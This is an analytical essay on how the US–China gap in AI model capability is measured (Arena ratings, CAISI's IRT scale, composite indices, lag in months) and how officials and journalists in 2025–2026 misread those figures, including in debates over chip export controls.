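Even a gap that passes all these checks is only a difference in points on a test. Officials and journalists usually want a simpler figure, such as how far China is behind the United States. In spring 2026 they had several to choose from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, put the American lead at 2.7%. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, put the lead at about 8 months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek estimated 3 to 6 months. CAISI interpreted the scores in DeepSeek's own technical report as implying only about 2 months.

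### The 2.7% in the AI Index

Stanford's figure comes from ratings on the voting site Arena. In March 2026 the best American model on the site, Claude Opus 4.6, had a score of 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That division would make sense if a score of zero meant no ability at all, as zero kilograms means no weight. On Arena, as in chess, only the differences between scores mean anything. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

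P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's score minus B's. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing a single prediction, but the percentage would change a great deal:

| Subtracted from every score | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Expected share of votes for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 500 | 1,003 | 964 | 39 | 4.0% | 56% |
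| 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 39 | 61% | 56% |

In Stanford HAI's report, the best model with private weights led the best one with public weights by 49 points. The report gives this lead as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in its main text. Dividing the lead by the leader's score gives 3.3%, and dividing it by the follower's score gives 3.4%.

The last column of the table is the meaningful one. If 100 visitors compared answers from the two models and nobody called a tie, about 56 would choose Opus 4.6, which is a small advantage. Because the votes measure what people like, two models can be close on Arena and far apart on hard technical work. Stanford HAI warns that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site, but still concludes that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed".

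The same 39-point gap looks larger when converted to time. The best American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gain takes a little over 5 months. This conversion is rough because it uses only two dates, but it shows that the same gap can be described as "2.7%" or "5 months".

Other percentages have the same weakness. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. Stanford's figure stayed in single digits over much of that period. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from an AI safety research programme, used three data sources and got results ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

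The study also compared 194 pairs of self-reported and verified scores. The self-reported scores were 5 points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. If both sides exaggerate equally, the effect cancels out when both scores are self-reported. But comparing one side's self-reported score with the other side's verified score could create or hide a gap as large as most of those SPAR measured.

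### CAISI's rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI chose the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

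Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance is 73% if θ is one unit higher than δ and 27% if it is one unit lower. CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

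CAISI then converted θ to a scale that looks like a chess rating. Every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and every 200 points multiply them by about three. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) V4 received a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high:

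| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The same gap in ratings can therefore appear as a large lead on a hard benchmark and a small one on an easy benchmark. This is an advantage over averaging percentages. But the zero on this scale is as arbitrary as Arena's, so scores of 800 and 1,260 don't mean that V4 is 37% less capable. Nor can the 460-point gap be compared with Arena's 39-point gap. Both scales use 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, but Arena measures the odds of winning a vote and CAISI measures the odds of solving a task.

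The choice of tests is especially important with the one-parameter model because it treats every correct answer as equally informative, apart from any weights the evaluator adds. When two AI models have attempted the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total always gets the higher rating. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. The only benchmark in a domain therefore counts three times as much as one of three mathematics tests.

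CAISI also had to choose a computing budget. It ran all agents in the same scaffold and allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Its later reports give the formula:

weighted tokens = tokens written + 0.23 × different tokens read + 0.02 × all tokens read

An agent might write 100,000 tokens and read 500,000 different ones, rereading them until the total reaches 15 million. That uses 100,000 + 115,000 + 300,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, so on SWE-bench Verified the agent would run out of budget just before finishing. CAISI notes that it tends to report lower scores on that benchmark than other evaluators do, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budget. If newer models gain more from large budgets, as the UK AI Security Institute found on several benchmarks, the limit may have held back GPT-5.5 more than V4. A budget in dollars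 could have helped V4, which cost less than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### The benchmarks behind the gap

CAISI's table of results is less one-sided than the 8-month figure suggests. These are its scores for V4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead over Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
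|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | +2 | 74% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 | 93% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | −1 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | −5 | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | −14 | 32% |
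| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | −16 | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 | – |

V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but three of those leads are only 1 or 2 points, which could easily be chance on tests of this size. The mathematics tests are also close to saturated. Most of Opus 4.6's advantage comes from three benchmarks. CAISI built two of them: CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) and PortBench (rewriting a program in another language). The third is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles only a few outside organisations may have seen.

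The weights increase the influence of these three. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine scores. The gap grows to 7.7 points when scores are averaged within each domain and then across the five domains, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a whole domain. Leaving out abstract reasoning shrinks it to 5.3 points. These averages only illustrate the effect, since CAISI's rating uses IRT and also includes older benchmarks. V4's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an IRT estimate too, based on only some of the challenges.

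Equal weights for five domains are easy to defend, but so are other weights. A bank that wants a model to maintain software has little use for scores on visual puzzles, while a defence ministry might care most about cybersecurity. No neutral set of weights would be right for both.

The choice of tests also explains most of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. CAISI's own tests found V4 similar to GPT-5, which was about 8 months old. Both sets of results can be accurate, since CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of reporting false scores and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

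### The case for and against secret tests

In a held-out benchmark, the evaluator keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The best argument for using one is that it guards against contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Private tasks also prevent developers from practising on the kind of question they expect. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that Chinese labs can keep up wherever someone can build a training exercise that mirrors a test in a popular index.

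CAISI also committed to its suite of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. This precaution works for public tests too. A developer that publishes a table after testing can choose which results to include.

The results do not show that contamination explains V4's low scores. V4 fell 30 points, from 74% on SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell 32 points, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may just be a harder test that separates models more clearly. V4's low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also evidence against contamination, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that benchmark as public. The three benchmarks are useful under either explanation, but only contamination would mean that V4's public scores are inflated.

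The main objection to held-out tests is that outsiders cannot check them. Researchers and developers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by reading the tasks and the code that grades them. PortBench could contain similar faults, and nobody outside CAISI could find them. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, so a Chinese developer has to trust an agency of the rival government. The results could still be right, but they would be more credible if an evaluator from a third country ran the same private tasks and got the same results.

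Even a private test may not stay equally private for every developer. In its later evaluation, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so the questions it sent to the American models left its control. There is no sign that any company trained on them, but the risk grows each time an evaluator reuses the same questions.

### From a score to a number of months

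Capability lag is the time since the leading side first had a model as capable as the trailing side's current best. It is easier to understand than a rating and doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero. But calculating it requires a date on which the leader reached the follower's exact level, and because capability jumps between releases, there may be no such date.

Suppose the leading country releases models that score 60 on 1 January, 70 on 1 May and 80 on 1 September. On 1 November the other country releases one that scores 72. That score falls between those of the May and September models, so the lag is somewhere between 2 and 6 months. A straight line drawn between those two models' scores passes 72 in late May, which gives a lag of 5.2 months. If the score of 72 has a margin of error of 3 points, the lag could be anything from 4.0 to 6.4 months.

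More generally,

lag in months = gap in points / leader's progress in points per month

Measurement error converts to months in the same way. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the best American rating on CAISI's scale rose by more than 50 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4's rating equals about half a month. The choice between CAISI's benchmarks and DeepSeek's changed the estimate by 6 months, a difference that error bars don't include.

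Composite indices combine several benchmarks in an attempt to depend less on any one of them. The best-known are the general index of Artificial Analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis chooses about ten tests and gives each a fixed weight. Epoch AI's method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, resembles CAISI's but estimates two numbers for each benchmark:

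expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. Its slope measures how sharply it separates models of similar capability, so a benchmark that barely distinguishes them has less influence on the result.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used both indices to estimate the lag of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The results, in months, depend on the index and on the way of calculating a lag:

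| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| Since the first US model that K3 failed to match | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Since the last US model that K3 beat | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Straight line between those two models | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Trend lines through each country's best models | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The first two figures for Artificial Analysis are the ages of two Anthropic models. K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 a month earlier, the estimated lead would have been longer without any change in what K3 could do.

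The indices disagree mainly because they emphasize different abilities. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already 7 months old. Moonshot's own table put K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but 24 of the 35 covered agent tasks or vision, and none covered cybersecurity or work with very long texts.

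The narrow range for Epoch's index, 4.4 to 5.3 months, also looks more precise than it is. Epoch AI had not yet published a full score for K3, so scaling01 used early results to estimate a score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models had been gaining about 14 points a year on the index and Anthropic's about 25. At those rates, the interval is equivalent to 2 to 4 months of progress, several times the width of the published range. An earlier estimate by scaling01, based on K3's score from Artificial Analysis, was 158.3, just above the interval.

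Trend lines depend less on the date of any one release, but drawing them requires choices. CAISI fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first of the leading models built to reason at length. A line that started earlier would mix two periods with different rates of progress. A trend line also describes a country's usual position, so it can lag behind a real change. K3 did better than the Chinese trend on both indices, and only later releases could show whether it was an exception.

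The uncertainty grows when analysts extend the trend lines into the future. scaling01's lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index. Both forecasts use data from the same companies over roughly the same period, so anyone who presents one of them as the trend in AI capabilities is in effect choosing between two sets of benchmarks.

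Some researchers doubt that one number can describe capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits Epoch's index with four separate abilities, partly because some tests are easy for people but hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent. A country would then have a separate lag for each of the four abilities, and could lead on some of them. Lambert adds that the abilities the field tests change every 12 to 18 months. American companies are spending heavily on work in areas such as law and accounting, where there are few good tests, so an index can show the gap closing while the lead grows in areas it does not cover. Lambert compares open models with closed ones, but most of the leading open models are Chinese.

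### Release dates and unreleased models

The calculation measures the lag between models' public release dates, because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model. The choice of date can change the lag by months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a limited group of users, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable, to the public.

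The Chinese trend on Epoch's index would reach Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027. The lag would be 12 months from the first of those dates, 11 from the second and 9 from the third. All three dates are reasonable starting points. Someone worried about a secret military advantage would measure from internal use, while a company choosing a supplier would measure from the public release.

If developers in the two countries wait for different lengths of time before releasing a model, then

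lag in development = lag in release + average US delay − average Chinese delay

If Chinese models come out 6 months after comparable American ones, and American labs wait 3 months to release a finished model while Chinese labs wait 1, the lag in development is 8 months. scaling01 suggests that American labs wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing. Published figures based on release dates would then be too small. But the Chinese delays are just as hard to observe, so nobody can correct the figures with much confidence.

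These examples also mix two kinds of lag. The figures for V4 and K3 measure how much earlier American models had reached the same capability. The 11 months to match Mythos Preview is a forecast, for which scaling01 gives a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. A new American record lengthens the wait for Chinese models to catch up, but it does not change the measured lag of a Chinese model that is already out. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. This gave Chinese developers a higher target but did not change K3's lag behind the American models of early 2026.

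The version of a model matters as well as its date. For its capability tests in July, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that normally block some requests. This was a sensible way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers could not use those versions.

### Estimates from July to December 2026

CAISI's next major evaluation covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These matches imply lags of about 6 and 4 months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, the latter of which was then less than three weeks old. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

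CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from 8 months to 6, but the two estimates used different tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had its largest deficit against Opus 4.6, from its table of results and added ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. On the eight benchmarks with results for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 was ahead on six and V4 on two, mostly by 2 points or less. The only large difference was 39% against 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4's score was an estimate. Part of the apparent progress may therefore come from the new selection of tests. CAISI committed to its suite in advance for V4, but measuring a trend also requires keeping the same suite between reports or recalculating the old lag with the new tests.

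Prompts affected the July results too. CAISI used an answer format recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. This difference is larger than any gap between the leading models on those tests.

Most of the later estimates cover only cybersecurity, where governments most want to know how soon anyone will be able to download models with dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. NIST describes a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI in which Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's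 index and put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models released 6 to 7 months earlier.

Estimates of the overall gap still varied widely in the autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The first figure is a percentage for the present and the second is a possible future lag, so they neither contradict nor confirm each other.

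The most recent direct comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). The institute ran both models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, and concluded that the gap of 4 to 7 months had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is about 4 months for people who use Moonshot's service and about 5 for those who want to run the model privately. The result also came sooner than scaling01's trend had suggested. In July, that trend showed Moonshot matching Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in late December, with 7 November as the earliest likely date. But three cyber ranges are a narrower test than a general index, and neither model completed the hardest range.

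## What officials, the press and the public concluded

Officials and voters usually encounter these estimates in a headline, a speech or a hearing, without the method behind them. Tracing a statement back to its source can show where one inference failed, but not how common misreading is, because prominent statements are the easiest to trace and are not a random sample. To measure how common it is, researchers would have to show people a benchmark table and ask what they think it proves.

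### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. In its paper, it set R1's scores beside those of o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% | +0.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% | −1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% | −4.2 |

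DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. o1 scored higher on MMLU, which has thousands of questions, and that is the only gap larger than chance would usually produce. R1 was about as good as o1 on most of these tests.

Outside results were consistent with DeepSeek's. Epoch AI measured almost the same GPQA-Diamond score for R1 as DeepSeek had published. Stanford HAI reported that R1 scored 1,400 on Arena in February 2025 and o1 scored 1,405. At that gap, voters would choose o1 over R1 about 51% of the time.

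Many people drew larger conclusions. Major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value amid what Stanford HAI describes as concern that more efficient training could threaten existing business models. Investors could not judge from the table whether that concern was justified, because it did not include either model's training cost. Matching o1 also did not mean matching OpenAI, which had presented its next reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

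Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of President Trump, who called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik before the United States had put any satellite into orbit, whereas R1 roughly equalled a version of o1 from the previous month. Senator Mike Rounds was calmer and told the same publication that the US was "on the right track" but had to stay ahead.

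The House research and technology subcommittee devoted its first hearing of the new Congress to DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Some lawmakers wondered whether DeepSeek's R1 model showed that US controls on exporting advanced chips to China had failed. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* urged Congress to keep the controls. In May 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told another House subcommittee that the controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*. R1's scores support neither side, because they do not show what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

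Later tests are also easy to misread. In September 2025, NIST published tests in which DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. But the American models included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1. The tests showed who was ahead in September, but they did not mean DeepSeek's January table had been wrong.

### How 39 rating points became a closed gap

Stanford HAI published its 2026 AI Index in mid-April. The project's lead, Sha Sajadieh, presented it to a Washington audience on 15 April at Brookings' event *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026). The report put the American lead over China at 2.7%, which it calculated by dividing a 39-point gap on Arena by a rating whose zero point is arbitrary.

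The next day, Fortune published *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). In this case the exaggeration came from Stanford's own summary, which used the words "nearly erased". The chapter behind the summary warns that secrecy and nonstandard prompting "make model-to-model comparisons unreliable". This warning applies mainly to benchmark tables, since a visitor to Arena sends the same request to both models. But it appears eight pages after the highlight that calls the gap "effectively closed", so few readers looking only for the main findings would have seen it.

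The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) made two further mistakes. It described the American lead as "less than three percentage points", as if the two models had scored, say, 90% and 87.3% on a test. It also reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in scores on several benchmarks, so they can't be compared with the newer one.

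Measurements on a single scale show that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2023. Rogelberg reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap of at least 300 points, voters would be expected to prefer the American model at least 85% of the time. By March 2026, that expected share had fallen to 56%.

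The Next Web also called the gap "2.7% and shrinking", and contrasted it with American private investment 23 times as large as China's. Yet the report's own figures show that the gap grew, with fluctuations, from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. The Next Web did warn that the investment figures probably understate Chinese spending, because the government also funds AI through channels that private databases miss.

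A misread figure can also end up in advice to governments. AlgeriaTech (2026) reported an American lead of "just 2.7 percentage points" and advised Algerian strategists to adopt open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. However, the 2.7% figure compared the American leader with ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, not with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's best score on Arena was 1,424, or 79 points behind the American leader, so voters would choose the American model about 61% of the time. DeepSeek's low price might still make the advice sensible.

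In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, still repeated the claim that China "appears to be erasing the U.S. lead". It also described the fall of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from third place on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid". China had no lead on that index, since two American models ranked above K3 when it was third. K3 then fell because new American models ranked above it, not because it had become less capable.

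Journalists had sometimes been more precise. Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025), which covered the previous year's edition, reported near parity on only two benchmarks.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The day after Moonshot announced K3, the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article relied on two results from Arena. K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It had also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking.

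Axios cited CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind, and suggested that this gap might have "collapsed". But Arena counts votes while CAISI counts solved tasks, and the gap on Arena had already looked small in March, a month before CAISI measured 8 months. A good Arena result for K3 therefore could not show that CAISI's figure had changed. Even Moonshot's own table was less favourable than the headline. According to scaling01, it put K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Fable 5 on only 12.

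Six days after the Axios article, the British and American institutes released a joint test of K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported this correctly. The headline limits the finding to cyberattacks, and the line beneath it gives K3's 32.2% beside an average of 76.2% for the top US models, with a note that the institutes had not named those models. Someone who read only Axios and someone who read only Shen could have formed opposite views of K3 because the two articles covered different abilities.

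The German outlet The Decoder also covered the test, in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its chart caption equates 400 rating points with "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task", but 400 points multiply the odds by ten, not the probability, which cannot rise tenfold from 50%. The article also suggests that the result supports American allegations of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A weak score in one field is consistent with distillation, but also with the company having put less effort into that field.

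The UK institute drew a more careful conclusion from its estimate that open models trail by 4 to 7 months. The Decoder reports that it warned against complacency because these models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Even if the gap stays constant, the public will soon be able to download models with today's most dangerous abilities.

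American legislators mixed the two arguments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a November joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The report's foreword cites an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview had five months earlier.

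Five months is not much shorter than six, and the evidence is a competitor's measurement of one skill. Barry estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which was probably the same model. The committees' case is stronger if it rests on the word "safely". They point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. That is a good reason to worry, whether the lag is five months or seven.

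### Whether export controls caused the lead

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 puts the model 8 months behind the US frontier and does not mention export controls. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026), published by the Geneva-based service Digital Watch, kept to that finding and described the 8 months as a result "in CAISI's aggregate capability measure". Others used similar figures to judge American policy.

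In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire argued that V4 showed that "U.S. Export Controls Are Working". McGuire relied on other estimates that put the American lead at about seven months, and gave the controls part of the credit for it. McGuire also argued that closing the remaining loopholes would extend the lead to years.

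To know what the controls contributed, an analyst would need two numbers:

effect of controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

Benchmarks can measure how far Chinese labs lag behind US labs, but not how far they would lag without export controls on chips. Suppose the lag is 8 months. If it would have been 3 months without the controls, the controls added 5. If it would have been 8 months anyway, because Chinese labs have less money, the controls added nothing. If chip scarcity pushed the labs to find more efficient methods, and the lag would otherwise have been 10 months, the controls shortened it by 2. Benchmark scores would be the same in all three cases.

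The opposite argument, that a small gap proves the controls have failed, has the same problem. Without the controls, Chinese labs might be level or ahead.

McGuire has better evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips. This shows that the shortage limits the company's service, but it doesn't show how many months the shortage adds to the lag in capability. McGuire also reports that US officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, the controls did not stop DeepSeek from getting the chips it needed for V4, although they may have made those chips scarcer and more expensive.

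Two colleagues in the same publication agreed that the United States was ahead but drew other lessons. Michael Horowitz argued that the speed of adoption matters more than the gap between the best models, because cheap open models spread easily. Jessica Brandt focused on distillation and proposed sanctions on companies that copy American models.

People also disagree about whether a given gap is large. McGuire presented seven months as a lead that was holding. Axios' *AI+ Government* said the lead might be "slim" because DeepSeek was "only about eight months" behind. Neither description follows from the measurement alone, because the importance of a gap depends on who is affected. Even a one-month gap may matter to an army that fears a new kind of cyberattack, though a company choosing software may not care about an eight-month gap.

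People can even make the same recommendation based on opposite trends. McGuire thought that the gap might be widening and wanted tighter controls. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic also wanted tighter controls, because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. Both may be right about the policy, but if tighter controls make sense whether the gap grows or shrinks, the size of the gap is not the reason for them. Anthropic also competes with the companies that the controls would restrict.

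A future change in the lag would be just as hard to attribute. Ahmed wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and cited export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation as reasons. If the lag does reach nine months, no one will be able to tell from that figure alone how much each contributed.

### Two testimonies to Congress

On 16 April, Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher on China at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on competition with China that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" and that American models had a clear lead across a wide range of benchmarks. In the same week, Stanford HAI was describing the gap as effectively closed. Chan's written testimony includes a chart from Artificial Analysis, whose index covers several kinds of task and was therefore a better basis for judging overall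 performance than votes on one website.

Chan did not use the lag to measure the effect of export controls. Chan testified that the controls helped slow China's progress by making computing power harder to get, but also mentioned the difference in spending. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan attributed China's ability to stay close to efficient methods, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation, and warned that the controls had also sped up China's efforts to make its own chips.

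In line with this mixed picture, Chan recommends keeping export controls but putting more effort into American electricity supply, open models and computing power for university researchers, and seeking common safety rules with China. These proposals would make sense whether the lag is four months or ten. Chan's weakest claim is that the controls slowed China, for which Chan gives a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how much. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* quotes Chan's shorter version of this claim at the hearing, that the controls "have bought us some time".

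Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, was firmer than the other witness that day. He wanted Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

David Feith (2026), a former national security official now at the Hudson Institute, testified to the Senate banking committee on 11 June. CAISI had published its 8-month estimate six weeks earlier, but Feith did not use it or any other benchmark result. Feith compared chips instead:

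- Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the difference could reach 17 times by 2027.
- In 2026, Huawei will probably make 62,000 to 160,000 chips, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, and the United States about 6.89 million. Huawei's output is therefore about 1% to 2% of the American total.

This avoids the problems of prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, and it is closer to what export controls are supposed to affect. But it measures a lead in chips rather than in models. Huawei's output also understates the computing power that Chinese labs can use. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries.

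Feith argued that smuggling and complaints from Chinese executives are signs "of a policy that is biting". They are good evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can legally buy, but they do not show how far ahead American models would be under stricter or weaker controls. Comparing the lag before and after a change in the rules might help, but the rules have changed often. By Feith's account, the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December.

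Feith recommended six bills that would limit chip exports, restrict sales of chipmaking machines, stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips remotely, make smuggling easier to detect, counter distillation and keep Chinese equipment out of subsidised American factories. The chip figures support the view that the United States has an advantage to protect. Comparisons of chips or models cannot show whether each bill would protect that advantage, because that depends on enforcement and on the cooperation of allies such as Japan and the Netherlands.

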